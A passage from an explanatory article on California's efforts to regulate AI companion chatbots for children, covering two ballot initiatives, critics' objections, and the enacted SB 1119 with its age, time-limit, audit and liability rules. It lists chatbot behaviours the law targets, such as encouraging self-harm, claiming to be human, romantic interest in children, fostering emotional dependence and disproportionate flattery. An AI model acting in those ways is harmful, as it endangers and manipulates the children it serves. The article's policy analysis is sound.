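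The critics found a real weakness but overstated it when they wrote that child protections applied *only* to severe harms. The rules on manipulation did not depend on the definition, and the rules on eating disorders and sexual content did not appear to either. However, a later clause limited the content rules to steps "consistent with" the company's own documented child safety risks, which the measure defined in terms of severe harm. A company could have used that clause to argue that it didn't need to do much about content that was merely distressing.

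The letter warned that the measure appeared to prevent class actions over harm to children under any law. Under the relevant clause, the Attorney General's exclusive power to enforce the new duties does not stop a child or parent from suing for actual harm under other state laws, provided they sue as individuals and not as part of a class. The clause does not expressly forbid class actions, but a defendant could have argued that voters meant to rule them out by protecting only individual suits. A court might have rejected that argument, but the drafters could have removed the risk by deleting a few words that seem to have helped only AI companies.

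**Enforcement by the Attorney General.** The critics were right that families could not have sued over a breach of the new duties. A mother whose son never got the required crisis referral would have had to rely on the Attorney General or find another law to sue under. The measure would also have barred anyone from basing a claim on such a breach under California's unfair competition law, Section 17200, which is often used to challenge unlawful business practices.

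Under the merged measure, injured users could still have sued under SB 243, and individual families could still have brought ordinary claims for negligence or defective products, as the Raines did. Families would have lost little and gained few new claims compared with current law, but they would not have had the guaranteed $5,000 per violation or triple damages that the Act offered.

**The supposed exemption for OpenAI.** Bennett and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, "in its current configuration as a nonprofit", was probably exempt from the rule on selling children's data, because the rule applied only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. This is the letter's clearest mistake, because OpenAI had restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the California Attorney General. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page highly critical of the company, describes the result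 as a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The privacy law covers for-profit companies of OpenAI's size, so the rule would have applied to it.

The letter also argued that ChatGPT might be exempt from the whole measure as a system used "solely for commercial use by business entities". That argument is weak because millions of ordinary people use ChatGPT. The critics' argument about voice assistants was stronger. SB 243 exempts a smart speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user, but the merged measure exempted voice assistants for consumer devices without that condition, so a talking doll that befriends a child might have been exempt. OpenAI had a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, though CalMatters reported that the two had yet to produce anything.

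**Secrecy and alerts.** The critics said the public would not see the audit reports and that the Attorney General could not identify dangerous companies. The full reports were confidential, but the measure required high-level summaries to appear in a public registry within 90 days, a requirement that Bennett and colleagues did not mention. The text did not specify whether the summaries would name the companies. The Act would also have made only summaries public.

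The measure required companies to alert parents when there was a "material risk" that a child would suffer severe harm, a much lower threshold than the certainty described in the letter. The critics had a stronger case when they complained that the measure gave companies no guidance on when an alert would be against a child's interests.

As critics said, the Legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to amend the measure. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two". The Legislature can reach two-thirds on this subject, as its final votes on AB 1064 showed. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes might have been the harder obstacle. One listed purpose was enforcement by the Attorney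 General, so a company could have challenged an amendment letting families sue, arguing that it contradicted what voters had approved.

The best argument for the lock is that it would also have made it harder for industry lobbyists to weaken the law. But that argument is more persuasive for a strong law than for a compromise full of untested definitions. California law did not require the lock either, since Steyer's own Act would have allowed amendment by a simple majority.

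Common Sense Media did not answer these points individually. In a statement quoted by LAist, it said the measure would be "the strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country", whether voters or legislators passed it. The merged measure was stronger than SB 243 in most respects, but weaker than Steyer's own earlier initiative on bans, penalties and lawsuits. At the January announcement, Steyer had presented his approach as practical, using any political tool that would get most of what he wanted.

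Bennett also objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the other advocates who had worked with him on earlier bills. The tactics also puzzled him, because advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and use it as leverage in the Legislature. Steyer had such a proposal in the Kids AI Safety Act, but he gave it up before legislators had to respond. OpenAI did not comment in time for the article. The following month, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure entirely.

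## Why did neither measure reach the ballot, and what became law instead?

Neither campaign seems to have come close to qualifying. The California Secretary of State gave Steyer from 26 December 2025 to 24 June 2026 to submit signatures for the Kids AI Safety Act. OpenAI's lawyer, Hiltachk, had from 10 February to 10 August for the merged measure (California Secretary of State, 2026). In a notice dated 7 July, the state elections analyst Hackeling (2026) told county officials that the Act's petition had failed because its supporters had filed too few signatures. Hackeling sent the same notice about the merged measure on 21 August.

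Each petition needed 546,651 signatures. The notices don't say how many were collected, but the California Secretary of State's list of failed petitions (2026) gives the date on which a measure about attorneys' contracts reached 25% of its target. It has no such entry for either AI measure, so both campaigns probably collected fewer than about 137,000 signatures, if any.

Money was an obstacle for the Act. Supporters first announced $1 million, but a petition of this size would have cost roughly $8.2 million at 2024 prices. The $1 million would have paid for about 66,000 signatures, or 12% of the number needed. After January, Steyer also had little reason to raise the rest, because he had agreed to back the merged measure. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to that measure, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why it failed too.

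### Why the sponsors shelved the merged measure

In early February 2026, supporters of the merged measure told reporters they expected to start collecting signatures that month, according to LAist. Instead, Common Sense Media met with the groups that had criticised the measure, and the sponsors put it on hold. They turned to the Legislature, the route Steyer had said in January he would prefer.

The deadlines also made that choice more attractive. An initiative must qualify at least 131 days before a general election, which in 2026 meant by 25 June, and counties need several weeks to check signatures. The sponsors therefore had to collect them by about the end of April rather than August.

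Few people in Sacramento wanted the question on the ballot. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter to senators, business groups opposed details of the new chatbot bill but praised the Legislature as a place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". The child safety groups that had attacked the merged measure also preferred to settle the matter in the Legislature. For business groups, another advantage was that they could keep asking for changes until the last week of the session.

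The sponsors could still have revived the measure because they did not formally withdraw it, so the coalition that EPIC joined in March demanded a full withdrawal. The coalition noted in its letter that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and that by the company's own figures more than a million users a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. It argued that a company with that history should not be drafting its own regulation.

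### The dispute over OpenAI's coalition

OpenAI then made the distrust worse through the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee that it alone funded as of April. The committee took up the campaign for a law, and in March it asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that some of the groups had not known this. Futurism, relaying the report, called the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. At least two groups left after learning where the money came from. Some of the sponsors' January emails to child safety groups had also failed to mention OpenAI.

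OpenAI's involvement was partly public. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report that named the company. But "joins" understates OpenAI's role as the only funder, which a small nonprofit would want to know about before lending its name. The Standard found the coalition's priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the complaint was mainly about disclosure.

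### Two bills become one

Legislators carried nearly identical bills in the two houses. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in the Senate. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried AB 2023 in the Assembly with Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) show that the bill started as only a statement of intent and then became a proposal to raise SB 243's minimum damages from $1,000 to $1,500. It gained the full set of rules only after that.

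In a July analysis, California Legislature committee staff described both bills as building on the shelved initiative's framework. Neither Common Sense Media nor OpenAI sponsored the bills this time, although the analysis lists Common Sense Media among SB 1119's supporters.

On 30 August, Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file, which left only SB 1119 under consideration. It passed the Assembly 64–4 and the Senate 39–0 the next day, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

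The bill had changed considerably over the summer. Politico reported that changes made on 28 August, three days before the vote, narrowed families' right to sue, and that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*, which relays the story, adds that a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. There is no good evidence that Altman caused the changes. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had been asking for several of them since at least July, including an end to punitive damages and annual risk assessments.

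### What SB 1119 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Legislative staff read that definition as covering general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027.

From 2027, another state law requires phones, computers and app stores to send apps a signal with the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Chatbot operators must use this signal. If they can't determine a user's age from it, they must determine it the way state law prescribes for addictive social media feeds. Operators that apply the child protections to everyone can skip age checks.

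The signal works well if a mother sets up her son's phone and enters his real age. If he sets up an old tablet himself and claims to be 30, the chatbot company will apparently receive an adult signal. The merged measure's requirement to estimate ages with software would have been more likely to catch him.

**Risk assessments.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The harms it must consider include physical and financial harm, serious invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination, and "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". The last item fills the worst gap in the merged measure, which counted only bodily injury from self-harm, suicide or violent threats. The June version of the bill required a new assessment every year. Tying assessments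 to releases seems sensible for products that change several times a year, but an unchanged chatbot may go years without a new assessment.

By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. A child who reaches the daily limit can still use another company's chatbot. Push notifications are off by default, and so is persistent memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Companies can leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

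**Harmful conduct.** Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing any of 14 things to child users. Some of these also appeared in AB 1064 and the merged measure, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human and asking for money to keep a relationship going. The list goes further by including expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and using flattery out of proportion to the context. The rule on romance closes the gap the merged measure had left for romantic role play.

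The list also has gaps. Padilla's office said that the law covers outputs that promote isolation from friends and family, but no item expressly mentions isolation. A chatbot that told a girl to drop her friends would break the rule only if it also did something else on the list, such as claiming a special understanding of her. The sexual content rule covers "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. The legal standard for obscenity is hard to meet, so an explicit story about two fictional adults might not qualify, whereas AB 1064 covered any erotic or sexually explicit interaction.

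**Alerts to parents.** The June version would have required a company to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm. The final law requires action only when the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The company can then either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line such as 988.

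Suppose a 15-year-old whose father has linked his account to hers tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight. The company can comply by offering her a button that calls 988, without telling her father. It has to notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. Padilla's press release overstates the text by describing parental notice as a requirement whenever there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The merged measure was stronger here, because it required an alert at a lower level of risk.

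One argument for the weaker rule is that some children would stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expected their parents to hear about it. Another is that some children are in danger from their parents, but the merged measure already had an exception for those children.

**Children's data.** Companies may not sell personal information they gather from children through a chatbot, even with a parent's consent. They may use it only for purposes the law lists, such as providing the service the child asked for or protecting users' safety. The law does not mention training AI models, and a company could argue that training on children's conversations is part of maintaining its product.

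Advertising is still legal, but companies can't target it with personal information from a child's conversations. The exception is interests in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. A company can show boot advertisements to a boy who says he wants new football boots, but if he says he hates his body, it can't use that to sell him protein powder.

**Audits.** Companies must complete an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and another every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This will probably exempt most companies that specialise in AI companions, the products that worried Common Sense Media most. The Attorney General receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause, but it stays confidential. Each company must post a high-level summary on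 its website.

The June version would have required the Attorney General to write audit regulations by 2028, publish yearly findings and give researchers access to anonymised audit data. None of this is in the final law. The law has two versions of the audit section, and which applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill by Bauer-Kahan, takes effect by 1 January 2027. If it doesn't, SB 1119's own rules on auditors' independence apply. The Attorney General's remaining task is to set up a system for public complaints by 2028.

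The Attorney General and local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and $15,000 for each intentional one. Setting penalties per child resolves much of the uncertainty in both initiatives about how to count violations. A company that negligently failed to apply the daily time limit to 100,000 children could owe up to $500 million.

Families can sue under this law for actual damages and legal fees, but only over violations of its rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful conduct, not over the sale of a child's data or a missed audit. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The June version let families sue over any violation and expressly allowed punitive damages.

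In the earlier example, a girl's family proves $40,000 in treatment costs and suffering after 60 violations. The Kids AI Safety Act would have given her $300,000. Under SB 1119 she would recover $40,000 plus legal fees, which may be too little to attract a lawyer to a difficult case against a large company.

### A six-month gap

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors: the AI disclosure, the break reminders and the measures against sexual content. TechNet had complained that companies would otherwise have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

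But the deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the replacement duties begin on 1 July. On a plain reading, neither set of protections will apply for the six months in between. Operators must still have a suicide and self-harm protocol during that time, and families can still claim at least $1,000 for each violation of that requirement. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and legislators could close it with a short urgency bill, which would need a two-thirds vote.

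### What survived from the two initiatives

| | Kids AI Safety Act | Merged measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbots | Ban if capable of listed conduct | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures |
| Biometric, emotion-reading and face-scraping products | Ban, with some exceptions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Risk levels, labels and public database of products | Yes | No | No |
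| Age assurance | Not a main feature | Estimation software and device signals | Device signals first, or protections for everyone |
| Time limits | None | Set by parents | On by default |
| Sale of children's data | With consent | With a parent's consent | Banned for data gathered through the chatbot |
| Independent audits | Yes, by state-certified auditors | Yearly | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
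| State penalties per violation | $25,000 | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |
| New damages for harmed children | $5,000 per violation (capped) or triple damages | None | Actual damages |
| School devices, AI literacy, social media liability | Yes | No | No |
| Later amendment | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

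Most of SB 1119's structure came from the merged measure: age assurance, parental controls, a published safety policy, confidential audits and a duty to take reasonable precautions instead of a ban. It also kept the merged measure's bar on private claims under California's unfair competition law.

The clearest carryover from the Kids AI Safety Act into law is the right of harmed children to sue over the new duties. The merged measure had dropped that right, and the law includes it without the damages formula that gave it most of its force. The idea of independent audits was in both initiatives and also carried over into the law. The law left out everything in the Act that was not about chatbots.

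The law also dropped the two-thirds vote requirement for amendments. This may be the most useful difference from the merged measure, because legislators can fix the alert rule or the list of harmful conduct with a simple majority.

### Who supported it, and who still objected

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, endorsed the bill in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, *Senate Bill 1119* (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), she described the bill as continuing the company's work on the merged measure. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with several of the protections the bill required.

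Both documents list the provisions OpenAI supports, and neither list includes the default time limits or families' right to sue. The letter argues at some length for keeping ChatGPT's memory feature for teenagers. The law mostly allows this for 16- and 17-year-olds, but a parent has to switch memory on for younger teenagers.

The other technology groups were less content. TechNet objected in July that fixed time limits make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. This is a good objection, and it still applies to the final law. A student whose parents have not linked an account is limited to two hours a day, even for chemistry revision, while the evidence of harm concerns intimate and emotional conversations. The final text also kept the standard of what would severely distress "a reasonable child", although the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued that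 no company can predict this, since a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old react so differently.

Some children's advocates thought the bill was too weak. In July, the teachers' union CFT wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective preferred language closer to AB 1064, which New York legislators had used in their own bill. The later rules on romance and emotional reliance met part of CFT's demand, but a chatbot can still present itself as a child's friend.

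The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that had campaigned against AB 1064, argued that the June version's ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers was too vague and might violate the First Amendment. Legislators replaced the phrase with the rule on disproportionate praise, which is more concrete but still regulates what a chatbot may say. Committee staff thought such rules would probably survive, reasoning that text an AI system generates on its own is not protected human speech. They cited a Florida judge who had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in the Setzer case. That case has since settled without an appeal ruling for other courts to follow.
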